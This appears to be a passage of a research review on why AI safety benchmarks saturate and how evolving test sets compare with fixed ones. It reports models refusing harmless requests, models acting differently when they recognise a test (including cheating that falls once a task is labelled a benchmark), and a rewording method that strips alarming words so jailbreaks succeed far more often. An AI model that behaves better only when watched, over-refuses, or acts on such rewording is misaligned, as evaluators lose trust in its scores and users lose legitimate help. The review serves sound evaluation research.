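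Rerunning old items can also reveal unannounced changes. On one commercial service, the TruthfulQA verdict was different for 34% of items after two months, when ordinary variation would have changed about 2%. A set can serve this purpose even if it can't rank the leading models.

### Whether a safety score measures one thing

The two-parameter model assumes that one ability explains all the answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating each language model's ability separately on each of the eight benchmarks and looking for common factors behind the estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

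The three factors were labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were nearly interchangeable as measures of strictness, with a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests, had a correlation of about −0.7 with both, so models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones.

The third factor, contextual harm, is the least certain. Some statistical criteria favored two factors, and the researchers are firm only that there are at least two. The two benchmarks that define contextual harm, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are also the only two of the eight that judge answers by phrase matching. Their results may agree as much because they share a judging method as because they measure the same kind of harm.

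A plain average over the eight benchmarks would mix opposing tendencies. When the researchers averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 adaptive items recovered the resulting ranking with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised this to 0.96. But the reversed scores reward models for refusing harmless requests, so the new average measures strictness very consistently but is a poor definition of safety and would be a terrible target for a developer.

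### The audit of HELM Safety

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined this question for individual datasets. Their October 2026 audit used the answers of 81 models on the HELM Safety leaderboard. They counted an answer as a pass only if both of HELM's judges gave it a perfect rating.

Even by that strict standard, average pass rates were 92% to 94% on the Anthropic red-team set, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful half of XSTest. Stewart and colleagues call all three saturated. Only HarmBench, at 67%, had enough variation for them to study its items in detail.

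"Saturated" has a looser meaning here than in the index. An average pass rate of 93% leaves about 70 failures per 1,000 items, and researchers can still use the Anthropic set to rank a broad group of models, as the short-test results show. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that these sets may still work for weaker models.

HarmBench has a different problem, which is that a single ability predicts its results less well than separate abilities for different kinds of request. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. They measured the error by log-loss, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the prediction gave to the actual result. The best version with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322, which corresponds to a typical probability of 72% for the actual result. Using separate abilities for direct requests, requests with added context and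 requests for copyrighted text reduced the log-loss to 0.258, which corresponds to 77%.

The copyright items, a quarter of the set, differed most from the others. A model may fail to reproduce a song because it never memorized the lyrics, and that failure is little evidence of whether it would decline to help with a crime. But even after the researchers removed the copyright items, using a separate ability for each of the other two types gave better predictions than using a single ability for both.

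The mixture also affects comparisons between companies. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability, the company still predicted the result on 13 items. Matching the models separately on each of the three types of request left only one such item. Two models with equal HarmBench scores can therefore have quite different weaknesses. The comparison used just 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, many of them closely related, so it is weak evidence about the companies themselves.

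### How far benchmarks agree

If two benchmarks measure the same property, they should rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. Knowledge benchmarks and reasoning benchmarks mostly agreed with others of the same type, but safety benchmarks often did not. Many pairs labelled as measuring refusal, bias or unsafe-content detection had correlations near or below zero. Scoring format was a better predictor of agreement between benchmarks than the stated concept was.

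Some widely used tests seem to measure something other than what they are named for. Accuracy on BBQ, one of HELM's five safety tests, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias tests. To answer BBQ's questions, a model has to notice that a passage doesn't contain the answer, and it can fail to notice because it reasons badly.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of a benchmark's prompts from the effect of its judging method. They ran 13 open models on five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies and scored the responses to each benchmark's prompts with all five judging methods. A model's unsafe-output rate varied more when the judging method changed (median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than when the prompts changed (9.9 points), though the difference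 was only borderline significant. On one benchmark's prompts, the average rate was 97% with that benchmark's own judge and 12% with another benchmark's.

Rankings were more stable at the extremes than in the middle. The safest model stayed in the top three for safety, and two models with their refusals removed stayed among the four least safe. One model in the middle, tuned for finance, moved across nine of the 13 places. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

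Safety benchmarks for agents agree even less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks and found a Kendall's W of 0.10. This statistic is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones, so the rankings showed no sign of agreement. The benchmarks covered different risks, and a model that refuses to help criminals may still obey instructions hidden in a web page.

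Low agreement has an innocent explanation too, because chance variation weakens correlations. If two benchmarks have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$ (the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models), a true correlation $\rho$ will appear as about

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho\sqrt{r_1 r_2}.$$

If two test sets each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.9 between them looks like 0.45. Near the ceiling, real differences between models shrink and reliability falls, so scores on two saturated sets can correlate weakly even if the sets measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues removed four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, but this would not remove every set that was too noisy to distinguish the top models.

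Correlations based on only a few models are unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) first found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety measures across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the 95% interval ran from roughly −0.94 to 0.22. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

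## Why fixed test sets stop separating models

A fixed test set can stop separating models for five reasons. Models may have become safer, so hardly any fail the items. Developers may have trained them on the items or on close copies. Models may have learned to react to the style of test prompts instead of the harm behind them. They may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Finally, the test set may no longer cover the harms that matter.

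The right response depends on the cause. If models are safer, testers need harder items, but if models have memorized the items, the low failure rates are partly an illusion. The score on the old items can't distinguish these cases. New items can, especially if testers write some in the old style and others with the same harmful aims in different words. These invented failure rates show what the first three causes would look like:

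| Why the model does well on old items | Old items | New items, same style | New items, different wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is safer | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| It trained on the items | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| It learned their style | 1% | 1% | 10% |

Several causes probably affect real models at once, so their results would be less clear-cut. Other comparisons are needed to detect whether a model recognizes the test or whether harms have changed.

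### Safer models

Developers train models to refuse the kinds of requests in these test sets, so some saturation reflects real progress. The best evidence of this progress is that new models also resist attacks they are unlikely to have seen in training. On Gray Swan's private test of chemical misuse, 1.4% of attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. In the indirect prompt injection contest, where people attacked the models directly, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded.

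Those rates are low, but they don't show how much of the improvement on old test sets is real, because no model from 2022 faced the same attacks. To measure that, a tester could run an older and a newer model on both old and new items. Suppose the failure rates are:

| | Old items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 30% |
| Newer model | 1% | 6% |

The two sets are equally hard for the older model. The newer model improves on it by 29 points on the old items and 24 on the new ones, so about five-sixths of the gain carries over to the new items and the rest is specific to the old ones. The older model should predate the old items' release so it can't have trained on them. Open-weight models are convenient for this because a developer can't withdraw or alter a copy the tester has already downloaded.

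The red-team study of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 made part of this comparison and found that adaptive attacks worked more often than fixed templates. But adaptive attacks are harder to resist anyway, and the study had no older model for comparison, so we can't tell from the gap how much of the resistance to templates came from familiarity.

### Training on the items

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. This spoils the score on a mathematics test, because a model can memorize an answer without learning to solve the problem. The effect on a safety score is less clear, because a model that learns to refuse a leaked request may also refuse similar requests, in which case part of its improvement is real. The safety score is misleading only to the extent that the model refuses the leaked requests but not similar ones.

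Leaks happen easily because researchers use the same public collections for training and for testing. Anthropic gathered its crowdworkers' attacks largely as training material, and HELM now uses a sample of them as a test. *Chain of Risk* and *HARC* (2026) both propose ways of making models safer. *HARC* trains a comparison model on the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, which is also one of the seven sources of prompts in *Chain of Risk*. *Chain of Risk* builds its safety method from a pool that includes about 41,000 prompts from those sources, among them HarmBench and StrongREJECT. A later HarmBench score for a model that uses this method would be hard to interpret.

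Two papers report how much safety training data overlaps with particular test sets. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checks a collection of safety texts used late in pretraining. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a safety filter and a scan of the 736,803 texts in the filter's training corpus.

| Training data | Test set | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining safety texts | BeaverTails | 196 of 1,000 |
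| Pretraining safety texts | XSTest, unsafe prompts | 3 of 200 |
| Pretraining safety texts | AdvBench | 2 of 520 |
| Safety filter | S-Eval, attacks | 10.0% |
| Safety filter | English prompt injections | 0.07% |

Of the 196 BeaverTails prompts, 185 were exact copies, and the researchers removed all 196 before reporting results. The S-Eval overlap was all in one jailbreak category, where the training data contained the public templates that surround the requests.

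The last row may understate the problem. The English prompts are translations of the same material as a Russian test set, and a scan for matching text in one language can't find a translation, so *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* doesn't count the 0.07% as evidence that the English prompts were independent of training. Text matching can also miss related material within one language. *HARC* found that PKU-SafeRLHF shared topics with the attack benchmarks but no exact prompts. This rules out copying but doesn't show how much a model could learn about the test from closely related requests.

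Exact copies at these levels can't explain most of the fall in failure rates. Suppose a share $c$ of the items leaked, the model handles all of those safely, and it fails a share $f$ of the rest. Its measured rate is

$$(1-c)f.$$

If 20% of the items leaked and the model passes all of those but fails 5% of the others, its measured failure rate is 4% instead of 5%. For memorization alone to lower the failure rate from 35% to 5%, about 86% of the items would have to leak.

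Repetition within and between test sets makes wider leakage more plausible. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared AdvBench's 520 items using numerical representations of their meaning. At a similarity of 0.95, more than 45% of the items were near-copies of another. After merging items above 0.9, only 207 remained. StrongREJECT also takes 25 of its 313 items directly from AdvBench. Training on a few dozen well-chosen prompts could therefore cover much more of these benchmarks than an exact-match count would show.

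The overlap figures also come from research models and one filter. Outsiders can't run the same scan on a leading developer's safety training data unless the developer shares it. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on prompt-injection detectors, says public prompt-injection sets are almost certainly in modern models' pretraining data, but doesn't measure this. It proposes testing on attack patterns created after the training cutoff, and checking whether scores are higher on sources that appear more often in public text collections.

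New attack patterns would help estimate how a detector will do in future, but a model could fail them either because it had memorized the old items or because it had learned the old style. To isolate contamination, testers need new items that resemble the old ones as closely as possible without copying them.

### Learning the style of test prompts

Many benchmark prompts make their harmful aim obvious by naming a crime, asking for step-by-step instructions or mentioning not getting caught. If safety training uses similar prompts, a model can earn its reward by reacting to those words. It would then refuse new prompts that contain them but might still help with the same aim when asked in more neutral language.

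Golchin and Wetter, who work at the data company Labelbox, tested this on ten models. They had a language model rewrite items so as to keep the harmful aim and remove alarming language. The table gives the average attack success rate, as a share of items, for the original wording and the first rewritten version:

| Test set | Items used | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
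| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

The procedure was designed using only AdvBench and HarmBench, so the result on StrongREJECT shows that it also works on a set not used in its design. No model resisted well. The lowest rate on any rewritten set was 70.5%, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GLM 5.1 on HarmBench.

The models' order also changed. On HarmBench, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rates with the original wording, at 0.5% each, and the highest after rewriting, at 89% and 83%. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between rates on the original and rewritten items is about −0.1 on HarmBench, 0.2 on AdvBench and 0.4 on StrongREJECT. Ten models are too few to distinguish any of these correlations from zero, but there is no sign that the original items reliably identify the models that do best on the rewritten ones.

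Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming words drive most refusals. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the rewriting changed the setting of many requests as well as their wording, and a change of setting alone can defeat safety training. A second version that changed only the wording would show how much each contributed.

GPT-5.1 both rewrote the items and judged the answers, so if it wrongly classified a rewritten request as still harmful, it could make the same mistake when judging the answer. However, the standard for rewritten items was stricter in one respect, because an answer had to be usable in the real world as well as unsafe, while an answer to an original item only had to be unsafe. The judge's mistakes would have to be very common to account for a rise from 4% to 88%.

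People could also disagree about how many of the rewritten requests a model should refuse. Once a request no longer sounds harmful, a model that refuses it may also refuse innocent people who ask something similar. Golchin and Wetter didn't design the experiment to measure how often that happens. A tester could rewrite harmless requests in the same way and count how many the model refuses and how many of its answers the judge labels unsafe.

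Over-refusal can be another sign of this cause. A model that reacts to style should both decline harmless requests that contain alarming words and answer harmful ones that don't. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern, since it scores lower on XSTest than GPT-5 and refuses few of the hazardous virology questions, but both results have other possible explanations.

### Recognizing the test

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior. If every model behaved perfectly whenever it recognized a test, scores would cluster near the top even if the models differed from one another in ordinary use.

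Developers take this possibility seriously. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness alongside external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the test. The company combines static tests with adversarial audits and with monitoring during training and deployment. The IAPS policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* cites work by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic showing that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability.

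Researchers often measure whether a model recognizes a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked OpenAI's o3 through part of its general capabilities training, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of the training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

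Newer models don't always mention being tested more often than older ones. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognized fewer tests or written about them less. Schoen and Nitishinskaya faced the same uncertainty with o3. In one test, the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model. The researchers could not yet tell whether o3 had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down.

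A different measure counts only cases where the model recognizes the test and changes its behavior. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports results from Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore that used a version of Anthropic's misalignment test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%, Kimi K2.6 60%, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. DeepSeek's reasoning showed that it recognized that the scenario was fictional but often didn't act on that, so a low score doesn't mean the model failed to notice the test.

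Recognition can change behavior in either direction. In November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. These were the cheating rates:

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

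The line made Fable 5.2 look much more honest and had little effect on its predecessor. This widened the gap between them from 23 points to 46, so recognition can exaggerate differences as well as hide them. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well for testers. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's objective shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between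 tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong objective.

Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* quotes Google DeepMind researchers who came to a similar view of Gemini. The model behaved less ethically when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. How a model interprets a test's purpose therefore seems to matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

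These experiments involve agents with opportunities to cheat, deceive or ignore a restriction, whereas crowdsourced safety sets mostly contain single prompts. Test recognition is probably a bigger problem for elaborate scenarios than for lists of direct requests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that hand-written and adversarial prompts can be "recognizable as tests". But a model that refuses a blunt request for bomb instructions because it looks like a test may well refuse a real person's request too, since the wording would be much the same.

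Alarming wording can reveal a test, so a rewording experiment can't separate recognition of the test from a learned response to style. A better experiment would keep the request unchanged and vary only the evidence of a test, as peralice did. Testers could also place the same request in an ordinary-looking conversation. If the rate of unsafe outputs then changes, memorized items and trigger words can't fully explain the change.

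### Harms that have changed since release

A list can also become outdated even if models behave exactly as they did before. Anthropic's researchers saw no attacks that involved writing code among those they collected from crowdworkers in 2021 and 2022. Models now write and run programs for hours, and a score on those attacks can't measure how safely they do it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access. The old tests may still have worked for the failures they covered. The case is good evidence that new uses can lead to failures that existing tests miss, but it involves an agent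 acting on its own, so we can infer little from it about how fast a list of harmful questions goes out of date.

Changes in law can have the same effect. If a country bans a type of output that no item asks for, a perfect score is no evidence that a model complies. A new law can also make an item's success criterion wrong, for example by changing the correct answer to a question about voting rules. It is unclear how often this happens to safety sets, and it would vary by country, so the same set could be current in one place and outdated in another.

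Unlike the other four causes, an outdated list of harms need not push scores together. A test set might still separate models very well on harms that no longer matter much, while missing differences on newer ones. To detect this, testers can write new items for both the original categories and recent incidents. If models do well on the first group and badly on the second, the list has become too narrow. If they do badly on both, contamination or learned style is more likely.

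### Whether publication is to blame

Akhtar and colleagues found no evidence that publishing a test set makes it worse at separating models, but their study included only four private benchmarks, so it was unlikely to detect such an effect. People often assume the effect exists because developers can train on anything public.

In the whole sample, 48% of benchmarks were highly saturated. If privacy made no difference, the chance that none of four private sets would be saturated is

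$$0.52^4 \approx 7\%.$$

Even the best possible result for private sets would therefore have missed the usual 5% significance threshold in this simple calculation, so the finding is weak evidence against the common assumption.

Publication may not be the main reason test sets stop separating models. Keeping a test set private protects against training on its items, but the set still saturates if models become safer or if its prompts have the same style as public ones. A private set can also leak without being published. Companies in the indirect prompt injection competition received the successful attacks on their own models, and AILuminate's hidden prompts come from the same pool as its practice prompts.

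Keeping test items private is still useful. If a model scores well on items that its developer can't have seen, a tester can largely rule out contamination and look at the other four causes.

### How long a set lasts

Nobody has a reliable figure for how long a safety set stays useful. Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. These figures don't fit a steady rate of decay. If the younger group averaged one year of age and 43% of the remaining unsaturated sets became saturated each year, about 94% would be saturated after five years.

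One explanation is that some benchmarks are too easy from the start, while others last a long time. Another is that people abandon saturated benchmarks, so a study of widely used ones underestimates how many older ones have saturated. Testing these explanations would require following the same benchmarks from their release. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies but chose not to reconstruct how long benchmarks last before replacement, because saturation depends on the models tested and the test procedure.

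How long a safety test set stays informative varies, and a set can stop being informative about one developer's models while it is still informative about another's. Claude models had nearly saturated the Agent Red Teaming benchmark a little over a year after the contest that produced it. On HarmBench's plain requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already near the ceiling in 2024, the year the set appeared, yet other developers' models were still far apart in 2026. Neo Research found that a jailbreak prompt about three years old worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but failed on Qwen3.6 Max and Kimi K2.6.

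Model generations may be a better unit than months. As the sample-size calculation showed, a tester needs the safer of two models to fail about 23 items in order to detect a twofold difference reliably. Suppose a set has $n$ items, current models fail a share $p$ of them, and each new generation multiplies that share by $r$. The set can detect a twofold difference for about

$$k = \frac{\ln(np/23)}{\ln(1/r)}$$

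generations. With 1,000 items, a starting rate of 20% and a rate that halves each time, $k$ is about 3. Ten times as many items would add only about three more generations, because each halving removes as many failures as half the set would supply.

The result depends heavily on $r$, which differs greatly between developers. On the newer prompt-injection set that Anthropic helped build, Anthropic's rate fell by almost two-thirds from one model to the next ($r \approx 0.36$), while OpenAI's fell by only about 4% ($r \approx 0.96$). If those changes are typical, the 1,000-item set would last about two generations of Anthropic's models and about 55 of OpenAI's.

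## Whether evolving test sets should replace fixed ones

A test set that distinguishes between a company's models for only two or three generations will soon need new items. An evolving benchmark adds them, either on a schedule or as models change. New items can spread the scores out again, but scores from 2026 and 2027 then come from different tests. How much that matters depends on where the new items come from and whether anything connects them to the old ones.

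### Repeated rounds of human attack

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform for collecting test items in rounds. The organizers put one or more of the best current models online, and people write inputs they hope a model will get wrong. The writers see the model's answer at once and can try again. Other people then check each apparent success, in case the model was right and the writer was wrong. When the round ends, the organizers train a stronger model, usually on both the old and new data, and make it the next target.

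Facebook's researchers had collected offensive messages this way in 2019, and Dynabench turned the method into a shared platform. Its four initial tasks were all classification or question answering with a checkable answer. Hate-speech detection was the closest to safety, and trained analysts wrote 41,255 entries for it over four rounds. Checkers confirmed that the model had misclassified about 44% of them. For roughly half the entries in the later rounds, the analysts also wrote a minimally changed version with the opposite correct label, so that a model couldn't succeed by reacting to single words. The last round's model scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests, so it had learned more than the quirks of its training data.

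Chatbots are harder to test in this way because open-ended answers have no fixed correct label. Kiela and colleagues suggest asking the annotator whether an answer is good enough. In safety testing, that would bring back the disagreements between raters and let attackers judge whether their own attacks succeeded.

Every new round also favors models that nobody attacked. Kiela and colleagues recommend using several different models as targets, but concede that this guarantees nothing about future models. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), which rebuilds a safety benchmark from existing attacks as new models appear, offers some reassurance. Of 13 models not used to select prompts, 10 had a higher attack success rate than the average for the models that were used. The prompts clearly worked on models other than their original targets, though the held-out models may have been less safe.

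### Competitions that feed a private set

Recurring contests can supply new, unpublished test items. The organizers invite the public to attack current models, check the successful attacks, and keep a selection secret for testing later models. When a new generation of models arrives, they hold another contest. Gray Swan's contests and private benchmarks work roughly like this.

A refresh needs rules as well as new material. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests programming ability in deliberately unusual languages rather than safety, has a more specific plan than most. Its first refresh is scheduled for 1 November 2026, with another every six months. Each refresh adds at least 40 private problems, all written after the refresh date, and reruns every reported model on the public and private problems together. The organizers publish overall scores but not which private problems each model solved,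 because a developer could use that information in training.

Rerunning every model is the most useful part of this plan for a safety benchmark, because each ranking then uses scores from a single test set. But forty problems would be far too few to distinguish between models that fail only 1% or 2% of the time.

### From new regulation to new prompts

Programs can also write the new items. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates AIR-BENCH 2024, whose categories are based on government and company policies. Its pipeline first searches 16 official sources, including the US Congress, the EU's AI Office and China's internet regulator. A language model then extracts clauses that might describe a harm. Further checks remove administrative text and anything that a prompt could not test, and a person reviews the rest.

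The program then compares each clause with the existing categories, working down from broad risks to specific ones. It either assigns the clause to a category or proposes a new one. In its first run, 31 clauses from seven jurisdictions led to 21 new categories, raising the total from 314 to 335. The additions include theft of a model's weights, autonomous cyberattacks and violations of children's privacy. The United States supplied 17 of the clauses and China six, so the new categories mostly reflect what those two governments have written about.

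For each category, a language model drafts eight prompts in the style of randomly chosen fictional people. A second model criticizes the drafts, and the first model rewrites them. The pipeline keeps five, adds versions with one common type of disguise, and translates everything into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. People can review the prompts at several points, but an operator can skip those reviews.

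The pipeline rewrote all the old prompts too. To see what difference this made, *AIR-BENCH Live* gave 14 models the English prompts from both versions, with the same judge. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. These are some of the results:

| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
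| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The new prompts were 0.06 points harder on average. With 670 English prompts, chance alone could move a model's score by up to about 0.04, so the small changes in the table may be noise. The scores of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 fell by much more than 0.04.

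GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept perfect scores because filters blocked every prompt before it reached the models. Rewriting the prompts therefore couldn't distinguish the two models or reveal anything about their training. The filters also blocked requests for professional advice that most of the other models answered, which suggests the filters might stop many legitimate requests. *AIR-BENCH Live* did not measure how often that happens.

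The 2024 prompts still separated the other 12 models fairly well. The standard deviation of their scores was about 0.15, compared with 0.17 on the new prompts. Their ranking changed more than the spread did, with a rank correlation of about 0.69 between the two versions. Kimi K2, for example, dropped from second to seventh. The experiment doesn't show which ranking is better, because nobody has an independent measure of how safe these models are.

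*BabelSafe* (2026) describes a more conservative update. Its builders change the rules behind the benchmark and regenerate the items from the same templates. This should keep successive versions more alike, but a model that has learned the style of the old prompts would probably recognize the new ones too.

### High static scores and low scores on generated prompts

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, report a much larger drop than 0.06. Five widely used models scored at least 93% for safety on a static leaderboard but below 70% on newly generated prompts. An independent judge and an appendix to the same paper give quite different figures for these models:

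| Model | Static leaderboard | Generated prompts, main result | Same judge, appendix | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% | 42.0% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 69.9% | 46.4% | 90.2% |
| Grok 4 | 97.0% | 68.6% | 74.7% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 51.7% | 26.3% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.1% | 55.5% | 52.4% | 94.5% |

Deniz and colleagues say the models refused less than 70% of the prompts, but the score also includes safe answers that are not refusals. The models labeled "Grok 4" and "Gemini 3" are the smaller Fast and Flash versions.

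The second judge, Llama Guard 4, measures only a small drop for most of these models and none for Gemini 3. It probably makes them look safer than they are, because its policy has no category for several of the harms tested, such as manipulation and harassment. The two columns from the main judge should agree, but they differ, and the paper doesn't explain why. For Gemma 3 27B, which isn't in this table, the two rates are 85.5% and 13.5%. The two judges rank the models similarly, so the ranking is more credible than any particular percentage.

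The fall from the static score also reflects a change in judges as well as prompts, since the tests on the static leaderboard have their own judges. Running the same judge on the old and new prompts, as *AIR-BENCH Live* did, would show how much of the fall comes from the prompts.

Some of the fall comes from how the builders chose the prompts. A language model wrote them from a database of real AI incidents and from earlier red-teaming material, over eight iterations. Three small models answered each batch, and the results guided the next one towards prompts on which models disagree. A larger group of models then answered all 4,656 candidates, and the builders kept 1,768. They gave most weight to separability,

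$$f_{\text{sep}} = p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of models that handle the prompt safely. It is highest when half the models pass and zero when they all pass or all fail. The builders also favored difficult prompts, so a model's rate on the finished set is no estimate of how it would handle new requests in general.

Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest score of the 24 models tested. Source-model bias may have contributed, since the models used for selection included several from the Llama 3 family. It can't be the whole explanation, because the selection also used Qwen 2.5 models and the newer Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99%. The ranking also hardly changed when Deniz and colleagues replaced the three small models with stronger ones and generated the set again.

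### Whether the generated prompts measure the same thing

The nine static tests behind the leaderboard's average measure at least two things. Seven test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two run a content-moderation program over the model's output and look for harmful language. Deniz and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite orders:

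| Static score | $\tau$ with the generated prompts |
|---|---|
| Average of the seven refusal tests | 0.67 |
| Average of the two moderation tests | −0.12 |
| Average of all nine | −0.02 |

A $\tau$ of 0.67 means that about 83% of pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings. The fixed refusal tests therefore predicted the new ranking fairly well, but averaging their scores with scores for a different property hid this. Deniz and colleagues recommend reporting the two properties separately, which would improve a static leaderboard without changing its prompts.

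Their explanation for the negative correlation is less convincing. They argue that models that refuse firmly get lower moderation scores because they produce little text for the moderation programs to assess. But a short refusal contains no harmful language and should pass. Something else in the refusals, such as a restatement of the harmful request, may be lowering the scores.

A check against HELM Safety supports only part of the argument. On the ten models that both leaderboards cover, HELM's published average had a $\tau$ of 0.60 with the generated prompts, compared with 0.51 for its refusal tests alone, so averaging did not visibly reduce the agreement. The original leaderboard's average also reached 0.47 on those ten models, so the near-zero result depends partly on which models were compared. One HELM component, XSTest, did run in the opposite direction ($\tau = -0.51$), presumably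 because cautious models refuse some of its harmless prompts.

The generated prompts may measure general caution as well as safety. Models that did well on them also tended to refuse harmless questions that sounded risky, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Qwen 3.5 models, for example, answered only 78% to 84% of such questions. Two people independently labelled 200 of the safety prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline and agreed on 93.5%, which shows that they understood the prompts similarly. But some prompts look harmless. One is a request for a stand-up routine that gently teases different wedding traditions without offending anybody. A model that writes a pleasant joke in response has done nothing wrong, but whether it gets credit depends on the judge.

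Programs that adapt to each model's weaknesses create another difficulty, because each model takes a different test. *AgenticEval* (2025) uses a model's failures to generate more targeted tests, and models' scores fall with each iteration. This is a good way to find faults, but one model may score lower than another only because the program found a more effective way to attack it.

### When further rounds stop helping

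Supporters of evolving benchmarks also hope that training on each round will keep producing better models. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, prove that this progress can stall after three rounds.

Their model makes favorable assumptions about the process. In each round, developers train a classifier that is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the current collection of cases. Annotators then find every case it gets wrong, and the organizers add those cases to the collection for the next round. The final system takes a majority vote among all the classifiers.

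If training were perfect, three rounds would be enough. The second classifier would make none of the first one's mistakes, because its training data would include them, and the third would make none of the mistakes either of them made. No two classifiers would be wrong on the same case, so a majority vote of the three would always be correct.

Real training leaves some errors. After three rounds, the error of the majority vote is then at most of the order of $\varepsilon^2$, provided that the initial collection resembles the cases of interest. With $\varepsilon = 10\%$, that is roughly 1%, ignoring constant factors. But however many rounds follow, there are situations in which the error never falls below

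$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8},$$

or about 0.13% in this example. The reason is a kind of forgetting. Each new classifier may get a small share of the collection wrong, and those errors can fall on cases that earlier classifiers had learned to handle.

A more elaborate design lowers the error to the order of $\varepsilon^3$ but takes much more work. The organizers run three rounds, combine the results into a single model, let people attack that model, and repeat the process until they have nine classifiers. In simulations of the simple design on image and language tasks, the error also levelled off above zero, although a perfect solution existed.

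Disputed labels make the problem worse. Shirali and colleagues show that if the share of cases with arbitrary labels is larger than $\varepsilon$, those cases come to dominate a substantial part of the collection. This is a danger for safety tests. Suppose that raters can't agree about 5% of 10,000 prompts, and that the model "fails" half of these because the verdicts are random. If it truly fails 1% of the other 9,500, the round collects 250 disputed failures and 95 real ones. The next version of the test would consist mostly of prompts that raters disagree about, and their share would grow as models became safer.

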